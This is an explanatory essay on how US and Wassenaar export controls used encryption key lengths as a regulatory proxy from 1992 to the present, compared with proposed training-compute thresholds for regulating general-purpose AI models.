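# Encryption Key-Length Export Limits and the Regulation of AI Generality

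## What is a key-length limit, and what would a legal line at AI generality be?

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the United States government decided which encryption software American companies could sell abroad largely by counting the bits in the key. Companies could export mass-market encryption, which is software sold off the shelf to the public, fairly freely if its key was 40 bits long. For longer keys, they usually had to ask for individual permission. This rule was a key-length limit. It used a number that any official could check as a proxy for whether US intelligence agencies could still read foreign traffic, which was the government's concern.

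Lawmakers now face a similar problem with artificial intelligence. Several laws and proposals put heavier duties on AI systems that can do many jobs than on those that do only one. Such a legal line, or generality threshold, also needs a measure that an official can check, and the usual candidate is the amount of arithmetic used to train the system. It is unclear whether such a line would hold up any better than the 40-bit encryption limit. The government had mostly dropped the encryption limits by 2000, so they offer a precedent with a known outcome.

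### Lists, licences and what counts as an export

An export control is a rule that restricts sending listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. The exporter of a listed item may first have to apply for a government licence. Officials look at the item, the buyer and the intended use, then grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions.

The United States has two main export control lists. The State Department licenses munitions, and the Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods, which have both military and civilian uses, along with some military items. This division, which Kerr and Casey describe in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, has outlasted the encryption limits.

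In the 1990s, the export rules for a product depended heavily on whether it was on the munitions list or the Commerce list. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study requested by Congress, compared the two. For items on the munitions list, the State Department had no deadline, could refuse on grounds as broad as the national interest, and could disregard foreign availability (whether a supplier outside American reach had a comparable product). Courts could not review its decisions. For items on the Commerce list, the Commerce Department had 120 days to decide, needed specific grounds to refuse, had to consider foreign availability by law, and was subject to court review. Most goods on its list needed no prior approval. The munitions list named broad categories, including cryptography, while the Commerce list described goods by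 their performance. The 40-bit limit was a performance figure that moved a product from the munitions list to the Commerce list.

The State and Commerce Departments still handle a large volume of export licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026) reports that the State Department authorised $226.8 billion in private arms deals in fiscal year 2025. Exporters who cannot tell which list covers a product can still ask the State Department for a ruling. The *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security reports about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, with an average wait of 62 days, and roughly $324 million in civil and criminal penalties.

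U.S. export controls cover more than physical shipments. Under the definition now in force, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), sending an item out of the country "in any manner" is an export. So is releasing technology or source code (the human-readable text of a program) to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as ways of making one. Such releases are covered because a control is meant to deny someone a capability, and a visitor who has learned how a device works takes that capability home. Fundamental research of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish is exempt, as the Bureau's *Deemed Exports* explains.

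The rules of the 1990s were less clear. The National Research Council found citizens, universities and vendors unsure whether they could lawfully discuss cryptography with a foreigner in the room, or teach it to foreign graduate students. A description of an algorithm in ordinary prose counted as "technical data", while the same algorithm in machine-readable form counted as a product. Clinton's executive order *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996) justified treating software as a product on the grounds that officials had to control it for its "functional capacity", whatever information it might also convey. The White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), a memorandum issued the same day, added that anyone can turn source code into a working program "easily and mechanically". Posting source code on an internet site that foreigners could reach would therefore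 count as an export, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions.

### Why each extra bit doubles the work

In secret-key encryption, the sender and recipient share one key, which both scrambles and unscrambles the message. The key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so *n* bits allow 2^*n* keys. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) compared the attacker to a burglar at a well-made combination lock, who can't hear or feel the mechanism and has to try one combination after another. Cryptographers call this method brute force.

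Suppose the attacker can try 90 billion keys a second. Rambus's *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed* gives that speed for a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) built with two partners in 1998.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | about 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | about 72 quadrillion | about 9 days |
| 128 bits | about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^20 years |

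On average, a search finds the right key halfway through, which halves these times but makes no important difference. Adding 16 bits lengthens the search from seconds to days. Adding another 72 lengthens it to several billion times the age of the universe, and even a machine a million times faster would need about 10^14 years.

Blaze and colleagues noted that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key, and they saw no economic reason to build products of differing strength. Vendors who shipped 40-bit encryption did so mostly to comply with the law.

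The arithmetic assumes that the cipher has no flaw that would let an attacker skip the search. Blaze and colleagues made that assumption and conceded that cryptographers regard it as rash. Key length therefore sets only an upper limit on strength. A 40-bit key is weak with any cipher, while a 128-bit key is strong only if the cipher is sound. This error suits a government that wants to let only weak encryption out, because a flaw can only make a cipher weaker than its key length suggests.

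Public-key encryption needs much longer keys than secret-key encryption to provide the same security. Each user publishes one key and keeps a related one private, so strangers can communicate without first sharing a secret. Every known public-key system can be attacked faster than by trying every possible key. In RSA, the best-known system, the public key contains a large number that is the product of two primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Finding them is hard, but vastly easier than trying 2^512 possibilities. Blaze and colleagues estimated that public keys must be at least ten times as long as secret keys to be equally strong, so by their rule of thumb a 512-bit RSA key is at most about as strong as a 51-bit secret key. The export conditions of the 1990s could therefore consistently allow 512 bits for the step in which two programs exchange a key and 40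 bits for the data itself.

### Narrow AI, general AI and the numbers that stand in for them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) defines narrow AI as a system designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones. One example is a chess program, which cannot draft a letter however well it plays. General-purpose AI can perform a variety of tasks. OpenAI's model GPT-5 handles text, images and audio, and people use it for anything from summarising contracts to writing software. The European Union's AI Act has a legal category for such models. Generality, in this sense, is the range of tasks a system can do competently. It does not require artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that would match or beat people at nearly all cognitive work.

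The border between narrow and general AI is already in dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt such models to other tasks, such as finding where small molecules bind or designing new peptides. Yet the report's glossary describes AI tools for biology and chemistry as "specialised", so a company could cite the report in support of either classification.

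Training an AI model produces a file of weights, the numbers the model has learned. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. Like an encryption program, the file can cross a border as quickly as it can be downloaded, which makes it the natural thing for an export control to cover.

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). A developer would need about 53,000 of those chips running at that speed for a week to reach 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

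Key length and training compute are both proxies, easily measured quantities that a law uses in place of the property it is meant to regulate, but compute is the weaker one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a model's capabilities as an imperfect proxy for its risk, and compute as a less direct one. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, accept that some models trained with a great deal of compute may be of little concern and that some trained with very little may be dangerous. A 40-bit cipher is certain to be weak, so a key-length limit offers a guarantee in one direction that a compute limit does not. Compute also does not measure breadth, since a developer could in principle use 10^25 FLOP to train a system that does only one thing.

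### What the line would be for

A generality threshold would let lawmakers regulate narrow systems lightly and concentrate on general ones. A general model is used in many trades at once, and its developer cannot have tested every use, whereas a chess program can fail only at chess. Heim and Koessler add that many abilities, such as hacking, can be used for both good and bad ends, and that people rely more on more capable models, which makes failures in those models more serious.

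A law might require developers of models above the line to notify a regulator, test the model, report serious incidents, and guard the weights against theft, or it might forbid training or release altogether. How accurate the line has to be depends on which of these it triggers. If a notification rule wrongly covers a harmless model, the developer has to do some unnecessary paperwork and testing, whereas a ban would stop the model from being trained or released. Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an initial filter, followed by closer examination to decide what safeguards a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* likewise argues against using a compute figure to settle whether a risky activity may go ahead.

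A key-length limit that triggers a review can act as a ban in practice. Formally, a key longer than 40 bits led only to a case-by-case review, and security officials told the National Research Council that they approved nearly all applications. But vendors told the council that they had held products back because officials had already indicated in preliminary discussions that they would refuse approval.

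### Five tests

Whatever legal consequence it triggers, a line of this kind must be measurable, track the danger, keep its meaning as technology changes, be hard to evade, and survive court challenges.

Few legal quantities are easier to measure than key length. For mass-market software in the 1990s, the State Department sent the vendor a random key and some sample data. The vendor ran them through the product, which passed if the output matched the known answer. Training compute is also a number, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. But in 2024 Heim and Koessler found no standard method of counting it, and people disagree about what to include. The EU's text counts fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1 per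 cent. That reason is weaker now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements come increasingly from work after the main run and from extra computing at the time of use.

Making a limit track the danger is harder, for encryption as well as AI. As the National Research Council pointed out, two copies of a good encryption program abroad posed no plausible threat to national security, while 20 million copies might, but the export rules did not depend on the number of users. For much the same reason, Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with the number of users.

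Both proxies drift as technology changes, but in opposite directions. By Moore's law, a rule of thumb, the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, so a key loses about one bit of protection in that time. Blaze and colleagues estimated that data which must stay secret for 20 years needed about 14 extra bits. A fixed 40-bit limit therefore grew stricter over time, because the software it allowed protected data less and less. A fixed compute threshold grows laxer in one respect, because developers find more efficient methods and can achieve abilities that once took 10^25 FLOP with less compute. Heim and Koessler do not conclude that regulators should simply lower the threshold, since cheaper computing also brings smaller firms within its reach, and experience may show that models above it are harmless.

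To prevent some forms of evasion, the State Department barred exportable mass-market software from letting the user change the key length or pass the same data through both approved ciphers. With AI, Heim and Koessler think evasion is largely self-defeating, since a developer who trains with less compute gets a weaker model. That is true for a given design and training method, but less so for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another and so acquires abilities that someone else has already paid to develop.

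American courts presume that a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they publish, is unconstitutional, and a licence requirement for source code looks much like one. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001) found that federal courts had split on the question, and that the outcome generally depended on whether a court saw encryption code as expression or as a working device.

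## How did the United States set its key-length limits, and why did it keep moving them?

Until 1983, every export of cryptography from the United States needed an individual licence from the State Department. Officials loosened this rule over the next decade in small steps, which the National Research Council listed in 1996. They let one licence cover many customers, transferred control of products that only verify identity or detect tampering to the Commerce Department, and from 1990 did the same for some mass-market software, case by case. In 1992 they introduced a key-length limit. Over the following eight years the government raised the limit, added conditions to it, and then stopped relying on it for most sales.

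| Rule | What could go abroad without an individual munitions or Commerce licence | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit RC2 or RC4 | Pass a State Department test |
| December 1996 | 56-bit products; any length with key recovery | For 56 bits, a plan to develop or market key-recovery products |
| December 1998 | 56-bit products; any length for favoured sectors | One-time review |
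| January 2000 | Any length to non-government buyers; retail products to any buyer | Technical review, then reports on some sales |
| October 2000 | Nearly all encryption to any buyer in 23 countries | File a review request by the time of export |

### Where 40 bits came from

The government negotiated the 1992 limit with industry. The National Research Council recorded it as an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, name the parties as the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications, and RSA Data Security, which owned the RC2 and RC4 ciphers. Publishers could get software that used either cipher with a 40-bit key removed from the munitions list quickly and almost automatically.

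The State Department printed the detailed conditions in its newsletter, *Defense Trade News*, in October 1992 rather than in the Federal Register, the government's official journal of rules, which let it change them without asking for public comment. The route usually covered only object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which buyers cannot easily modify. The same product's source code generally stayed on the munitions list.

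The reason the parties settled on 40 bits is poorly documented. The National Research Council's committee, 13 of whose 16 members held security clearances, could find no specific analytical basis for the figure and thought it was most likely a political compromise among everyone involved. Many people outside government thought the NSA simply approved for export whatever it could easily break. The committee pointed out that, if so, approval would prove a product was weak, and the government and vendors could never agree on an exportable strength that customers would trust.

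Diffie and Landau doubt that 40 bits pleased either side. In 1992 a personal computer could find a 40-bit key in about a month, too soon for anyone protecting product plans, let alone personnel files. But even 40-bit encryption was a problem for the NSA, because an interception system has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording and cannot stop to break each one. If even a few per cent of the world's traffic had been encrypted this way, the sorting would have become very difficult. The agency might have resisted a higher number for this reason, but that is an inference from its interests and is weak evidence of how the negotiators arrived at 40.

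### Buyers who could have more

The limit never applied to everyone. Banks could buy encryption of any strength for moving money, because security officials wanted the world's financial system to be secure and banks were then the main customers for encryption. The State Department also generally licensed stronger products, often with 56-bit keys, for American-controlled firms abroad and for banks' internal communications.

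The regulations did not include these last two practices, so a vendor often could not find out in advance whether a foreign customer counted as American-controlled. The National Research Council heard that intruders had broken into one multinational's support office in China and apparently copied papers and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, so the exception for American-controlled firms was hard to apply.

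Diffie and Landau think the problem was the choice of measure. Officials had tried to separate military from civilian encryption by strength, as one might separate artillery from hunting rifles by calibre. But a cipher good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message. Once officials accepted that banks needed strong encryption, they had to judge exports by the buyer.

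### Key recovery

The government also tried allowing strong encryption while keeping the ability to decrypt it. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key while two federal agencies each held part of what was needed to decrypt them. AT&T had announced an encrypted telephone the year before, and officials wanted to prevent a mass market in phones that police could not tap. According to the National Research Council, nearly all the written comments opposed the plan. The government still made it a voluntary standard in 1994, but few adopted it. In 1995 the government offered to make 64-bit encryption software easier to export if an approved party held a copy of the keys.

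Lotus, which made the office software Notes, reached 64 bits through a separate bargain with the NSA. The export version released in January 1996 encrypted 24 of the 64 bits under the NSA's public key, so the agency had to search only 40 bits, while any other attacker had to search all 64. Kaufman (1996) presented the design as exportable strong cryptography in *Differential Workfactor Cryptography*, a Lotus paper he posted to a public mailing list.

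In May 1996 a National Research Council committee advised a different course, concluding that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. It recommended relaxing export controls progressively without abolishing them, and making it easy to export products that used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher that the government had adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified data. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* summarises the committee's other main recommendations. No law should bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption at home. The government should experiment with key escrow, an earlier name for key recovery, but should not promote it aggressively, because nobody had proved that it worked. The committee also held that the public could debate the subject adequately without classified information.

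The administration adopted the committee's recommended key length but ignored its advice on escrow. The interim rule in the Federal Register (1996) for 30 December moved all encryption, except products designed for military use, from the munitions list to the Commerce list. Products with keys of up to 56 bits could then be exported under a licence exception, a standing permission that replaces individual licences. To qualify, the manufacturer had to submit a plan for developing or marketing key-recovery products, and it had to renew the permission every six months by meeting the plan's milestones. The exception was to end after two years. Products that already had key recovery could be exported with keys of any length once Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration had approved both the product and the agent who would hold the keys.

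Industry gained less from the move to the Commerce list than it might have expected. Clinton's executive order exempted encryption from the Commerce Department's usual duty to consider whether similar products were available abroad, and gave the Justice Department a vote on encryption exports. FindLaw's *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle*, written by lawyers who handled applications in 1997, said that the FBI and the NSA now had an effective veto. Confirming that a product qualified for a licence exception was supposed to take 15 days but had taken up to four times as long. A firm that failed to get the exception was unlikely to get a licence either.

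With key recovery, reviewers began checking whether the government could obtain the key, rather than whether it could break the encryption, as they had under the 40-bit limit. Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) describes a scheme in which government-approved agents would keep users' private keys on file, and federal officials with a court order could quickly get copies. The 1996 rule also favoured designs with no spare key, provided that officials with legal authority could read the text without the user's cooperation or knowledge. One client of the lawyers writing for FindLaw encrypted its data twice. On a lawful request, the client would remove the strong outer layer and hand over the data still encrypted with a 40-bit key, which the government would then break by itself.

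Firms disliked this because they doubted that foreign customers would buy a product to which the American government could get the key, and they objected on principle to officials choosing who could hold keys. Many did want spare keys for stored files, because employees lose keys and companies still need the records. But the Congressional Research Service noted that it was less clear whether anyone would pay for the same feature in live communications, which the police also wanted to read. Some firms cooperated, and a group of them formed the Key Recovery Alliance in 1996 to work out how to make such products sell.

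The export rule was also meant to influence what Americans used. The law put no limit on encryption at home, but few companies wanted to pay to build one version for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else, so conditions on exports shaped domestic products too. In September 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, went further and told a Senate subcommittee that he wanted to require manufacturers to build key recovery into products sold in the United States. Vice President Gore replied that this was the FBI's view and that the administration's policy had not changed.

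### The exceptions overtake the rule

The administration began making exceptions to key recovery within five months. In May 1997 it said it would approve products designed for financial transactions at any key length, without requiring key recovery. According to FindLaw's lawyers, Freeh called this a reward for the banks' history of cooperation with law enforcement. Guidelines issued in July 1998 extended the exception to banks in 45 countries. According to *Encryption*, the Bureau of Export Administration's review of the controls, this covered the world's 100 largest banks and almost 70 per cent of the world's financial institutions.

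By then the Commerce Secretary, William Daley, had said publicly that the policy was right but its implementation a failure. In September 1998, before the two-year window had closed, the administration dropped the policy's central condition, that makers of 56-bit products promise key recovery. Regulations issued on 31 December let companies export these products, after a one-time review, to any country except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. American companies could send encryption of any key length to their own subsidiaries outside the barred countries. Insurers, health and medical users and, with some restrictions, online merchants received much the same treatment as banks.

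An exporter now had to know the key's length, whether anyone could recover the key, the customer's business and location, and sometimes what the customer meant to do with the product. Diffie and Landau recall that users around the world had meanwhile come to expect 128-bit keys, and that arguments about whether they needed keys that long had little effect.

On 16 September 1999 Gore announced that key length would stop being the main test. The regulations followed on 14 January 2000, after the government had widened a draft that companies and privacy groups criticised. A firm could now export encryption of any length to any non-government buyer outside the seven barred countries, 30 days after submitting the product for technical review. Retail products could go to foreign governments as well. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) explains that a retail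 product had to be generally available to the public, be easy to install, and use cryptography that the customer could not easily change. High-end routers and other network equipment did not qualify.

The rules still included lower key-length thresholds, but the government exercised little control over products below them. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000) lists 56-bit products, mass-market products of up to 64 bits and 512-bit key-management products as decontrolled, in line with what Wassenaar Arrangement members had agreed in 1998.

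The rules now depended mainly on the kind of customer and product, which was probably closer to what the NSA cared about than any key length had been. Diffie and Landau observe that American interception is aimed chiefly at national communications systems, and the retail category excluded products for protecting those systems. But the new test was harder to apply than a key-length limit, because it was not always clear whether a buyer, such as a telephone company partly owned by a foreign state, counted as a government.

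The change was large in practice. Between January and the end of September 2000, the bureau handled 680 requests to review encryption stronger than 64 bits, covering 1,077 items, of which 65 per cent qualified as retail. Licence applications for encryption fell by 37 per cent from the previous fiscal year, to 1,094, of which the bureau refused nine. Outright refusals had been rare before too, at 13 out of 1,753 in fiscal year 1998, so exporters benefited mainly from not having to apply.

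The October 2000 rule went further for close allies. The European Union had decided in June to free encryption exports among its members and several partners. In response, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) removed the 30-day wait and the distinction between government and private buyers for 23 countries: the 15 EU members, Australia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Poland and Switzerland. Companies commenting on the January rule had complained that it was too complex and required too many reports. The bureau reduced the reporting requirements. It also stopped requiring prior review of products whose only controlled feature was short-range wireless encryption, giving refrigerators, microwaves and washing machines as examples.

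### Why the government gave way

Diffie and Landau list many causes for the retreat. They are well informed but not neutral, since both worked at Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in freer exports. Some of the causes they list, such as the growth of the internet and of open-source software, built up over years. Those causes help explain why the controls were under pressure, but are less help in explaining why the government retreated in September 1999.

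Pressure from Congress fits the date best. The Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act would have relaxed the controls by statute. By July 1999 it had 257 co-sponsors in the House, a majority, and five committees had reported it. Diffie and Landau argue that the administration relaxed the controls itself to keep authority over them, because it could revise a regulation alone but not a statute. That is plausible, though the bill was in a weaker position than they suggest. It was 33 co-sponsors short of the two-thirds of a full House needed to override a veto. The Congressional Research Service records that the five committees had produced contradictory versions, and that those from the Armed Services and Intelligence committees increased the President's power to restrict exports.

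Industry had organised much of the pressure. In March 1998 more than 100 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, America Online and the National Rifle Association, formed a coalition to lobby against the controls and against mandatory key recovery. They could cite an estimate by the Economic Strategy Institute that existing policy would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. The estimate included indirect effects throughout the economy, and its wide range suggests that it involved a lot of guesswork. Politics may have mattered more than the estimate, since Gore was running for president and Diffie and Landau note that Silicon Valley's support looked crucial to his campaign.

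Foreign competition is well documented as a cause of the October 2000 rule, which gives the European decision as its reason. The evidence is mixed for the earlier and larger relaxation of the limits. In its 1998 review of the policy, the Bureau of Export Administration still maintained that American encryption was better and that foreign rivals did not seriously threaten its lead, though it conceded that some rivals were using the American controls to advertise their own products. Officials may have been publicly defending a position they no longer held with much confidence, but the review does not show this.

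The courts added another reason to move the limits. In May 1999 a federal appeals court held that licensing the export of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, and the new regulations later gave the government grounds to seek the case's dismissal as moot. The case helps explain why the January rule treated published source code so leniently, but it explains less about finished commercial products, which were not at issue.

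The security agencies may also have lost interest in the controls. Officials had defended them in public by talking about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. According to Diffie and Landau, this pushed policy towards what the police needed, which was access to particular people's messages under a court order. The intelligence agencies wanted to sift foreign traffic in bulk, and they became less vocal supporters as they saw proposals that would not help them do so. The armed forces also hoped to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, which would be secure enough only if vendors had a reason to build strong encryption into it. This account is hard to test from outside. The Defense and Justice departments were still opposing the bills in Congress in 1999, though they could have opposed a statute while accepting a regulation that they would help to administer.

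The bills and the lobbying behind them therefore best explain the timing, but not why the government abandoned the key-length limit instead of raising it again. A 1999 Senate bill would have raised the limit to 64 bits immediately and, by 2002, allowed 128-bit products that used a planned new federal standard. But by granting exceptions, the government had already conceded that banks, hospitals, insurers and shops needed strong encryption, and as commerce moved online it became hard to identify ordinary customers who did not need it.

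### What remains

After 2000 the government could still review products before sale, require reports afterwards, and license sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and countries of concern. It has since narrowed its review and reporting powers. A later rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, as the export bureau is now called, let companies export mass-market products above 64 bits to most destinations without a licence after a 30-day review. In 2010 the bureau eased the review requirement for products of less concern to national security.

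The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, last amended in February 2025, sets out the current exception. Exporters can classify most ordinary products themselves and ship them at once. If the bureau has not already classified a product, the exporter may have to list it in a yearly report under the bureau's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 742*, which was still in force in August 2026. More sensitive products need a classification request and, for many destinations, a 30-day wait. These include source code that is not public, encryption customised for governments, and tools for breaking into networks. Their sellers must generally also report sales twice a year. The exception does not cover countries that the United States embargoes or lists as supporters of terrorism.

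One part of this text still sets a key-length limit. Network equipment falls into the more sensitive group if its symmetric keys exceed 80 bits and it also passes a threshold of scale, such as carrying at least 250 megabits of encrypted traffic a second over a wide-area network. Modern products routinely use 128 bits or more, so their classification now depends mostly on the scale threshold. Requests and reports still go to a reviewer at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters.

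## How did the Wassenaar Arrangement define controlled encryption, and why did it need so many exceptions?

American export rules could not restrict encryption written in Germany or Japan. The United States needed other governments to control the same products, so it sought their agreement through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose member states keep common lists of arms and dual-use goods. In December 1998, the members agreed on the 56-bit and 64-bit key-length thresholds that remained in American rules after 2000.

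### Common lists, national laws

The Arrangement replaced CoCom, the Cold War committee through which seventeen states withheld technology from the Soviet bloc and China. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) points out that Wassenaar has no mechanism like CoCom's for reviewing or vetoing another member's exports. It also names no target countries, and its membership is more mixed, including both Russia and Ukraine. China, Israel and Brazil were not members as of 2019.

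Members decide by consensus what goes on the lists. Each government then writes the lists into its own law, grants or refuses licences, and punishes offenders. Joint enforcement is largely limited to discussions like the one at the December 2025 meeting, where the 42 members "shared experiences" of licensing and enforcement, according to a statement by the Wassenaar Arrangement.

Consensus gives every member a veto over the text. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *EU updates dual-use control list*, reports that Russia has used its veto to block updates since 2022, and that several EU states responded with differing national lists. The 2025 meeting still agreed on some changes, but the EU now also lists items that its members have promised to control without a formal Wassenaar decision. *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) includes quantum computers among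 that year's new entries.

Agreed changes take effect at different times in different places. In the EU, a change binds all member states directly once the European Commission updates its list, published as *List of dual-use items* (2025). The 2025 changes reached EU law on 20 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). Britain planned to adopt them in early December, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026). Licensing practice also varies. Britain long offered a special open licence for cryptographic goods. Military Technologies' *UK stops issuing cryptographic open export licences* (2026) reports that Britain stopped issuing new ones on 1 December 2026 and now directs those exporters to its ordinary military and dual-use licences.

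### The 1998 deal

Before 1998 the common list covered encryption of every strength, but a general exemption for software sold to the public also applied to encryption. A member could therefore let its companies export mass-market software with keys of any length, while the United States limited its own vendors to 40 or 56 bits. The Bureau of Export Administration called this a loophole that the members had to close.

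The deal replaced the general exemption for encryption with a new Cryptography Note, which exempted mass-market products only up to 64 bits but covered hardware as well as software. The deal also loosened other controls. It removed products with keys of 56 bits or less from the list and ended controls on encryption in some consumer goods, such as DVD players and home cordless telephones.

They also ended the requirement to report encryption exports and moved encryption off the Sensitive List, which an American guide, *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, describes as covering "militarily critical" items. Ruohonen and Kimppa trace the exemption for short keys to a request from the United States and its technology industry.

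According to the Congressional Research Service, the new cap required members to review mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits under their own export control systems. It did not require them to refuse any export, so strict and lenient governments could both comply.

The members later removed the 64-bit cap. The Cryptography Note in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) contains no key length, but the 56-bit threshold remains elsewhere in the list.

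### Reading the encryption entry

Encryption has its own part of the dual-use list, Category 5, Part 2. An exporter can begin checking whether the main entry covers a product by looking at its algorithm.

| Type of algorithm | Covered when | Common size today |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (one shared key) | Key longer than 56 bits | 128 or 256 bits |
| Based on factoring, such as RSA | Number longer than 512 bits | 2,048 bits or more |
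| Based on discrete logarithms in a finite field | Field larger than 512 bits | 2,048 bits or more |
| Based on elliptic curves | Group larger than 112 bits | 256 bits |
| Quantum-resistant: lattices, isogenies or random codes | Always | No common measure |

The first four thresholds are roughly equivalent. The best general attack on an elliptic-curve group of *n* bits takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps, so a 112-bit group takes about 2^56 steps to break, the same as trying every 56-bit key.

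A product at or below these sizes falls outside the main entry, though the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Key Length* reminds American exporters to check the other entries before assuming that it is uncontrolled. Nearly all modern products exceed these sizes, so whether they need a licence depends on the rest of the entry.

The entry also covers only cryptography "for data confidentiality", which it defines by listing what does not count. The exclusions include authentication (proving who someone is), digital signatures, and checks that nobody has altered a file. RSA can both sign and encrypt messages, but a product that uses it only for signing is not controlled even with a 4,096-bit key, while one that uses it to encrypt email may need a licence at 1,024 bits. This distinction makes sense if the aim is to protect intelligence gathering, because a signature hides nothing from an eavesdropper.

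The entry also excludes encryption that supports entertainment, mass commercial broadcasts or medical records management, even though this encryption does hide data. The members seem to have judged these markets harmless, whatever cipher the products used.

The exporter then has to ask what the product is mainly for. The entry covers computers, communications and networking equipment, and products whose primary function is information security. It covers anything else only if the encryption supports a secondary function and comes from a built-in part that the list would control if sold alone. Suppose a printing press encrypts its link to the maker's repair service. The press is not covered if the encryption comes from an ordinary mass-market module, but the whole press is covered if the maker builds in a specialised encryption board that is itself on the list.

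Products that are still covered may be exempt under one of ten lettered exclusions. Several concern civilian goods such as smart cards, banking equipment and mobile phones. One exempts devices made for a particular civilian industry if they encrypt only readings such as temperature or flow rate. Some exclusions also set numerical limits, but on the scale of use. A cordless telephone must have a range under 400 metres, and a small mobile base station may transmit at no more than 0.1 watts and serve at most 16 users at once.

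The Cryptography Note is broader than any of these. It exempts a product with encryption of any strength if shops or websites sell it to the public without restriction, the buyer can install it without much help and cannot easily change the encryption, and the maker gives the authorities details on request. A further note requires that the product interest a wide range of people and businesses, and that buyers can find out the price without consulting the seller. National authorities may weigh the quantity sold, the typical customer and the technical skill required. Two governments could apply these criteria in good faith and disagree. Governments also differ in when they check products. The note requires details only on request, but the United States for years required a review before many mass-market exports.

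Software "in the public domain" is also exempt, under a general note that covers the whole dual-use list. The members ended the general exemption for retail encryption software in 1998, but the 2022 text still exempts public-domain software. A company selling a specialised encryption program to a few corporate clients may therefore need an export licence even if anyone can download the same cipher for free.

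The exceptions accumulated because the members left the threshold at 56 bits. As phones, bank terminals, laptops and eventually household appliances adopted longer keys, the members had to write descriptions that exempted them. Raising the threshold would have freed the same products with less drafting, but it would also have freed military and government systems that used the same ciphers. Exceptions based on purpose and market let the members keep control of those systems, but made the entry so complex that it takes a specialist to read. The threshold itself has attracted little attention since. In the EU's 2025 update, the only change to this part of the list was to move the definition of "symmetric algorithm".

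### Algorithms that no key length describes

Among public-key systems, the original thresholds covered only those based on factoring or discrete logarithms, problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Cryptographers had been designing replacements based on other problems, and these fell outside the definitions however strong they were. Wassenaar members therefore added three families of quantum-resistant algorithms. The United States adopted the addition in 2019, in a rule covering five technologies that it called essential to national security, as Inside Quantum Technology's *BIS Adds Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms to List of Technologies* reports.

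The members set no minimum size for these algorithms, and a single minimum probably would not have worked. The smallest version of Kyber, which depends on a problem about grids of points called lattices, has a public key of 800 bytes. The smallest version of Classic McEliece, which depends on the difficulty of decoding random codes, has a public key of about 261,000 bytes. Their designers claim the same category of security for both. A threshold in bits would have had to differ for every family of algorithms, and perhaps for every design.

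The entry has no numerical threshold, so it covers algorithms regardless of their strength. One of its examples is Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation, which depends on relations between elliptic curves. In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke its smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core. The list members issued that December still named it. An exporter could therefore need permission to send a broken algorithm abroad, but not a 56-bit cipher that takes far more work to break.

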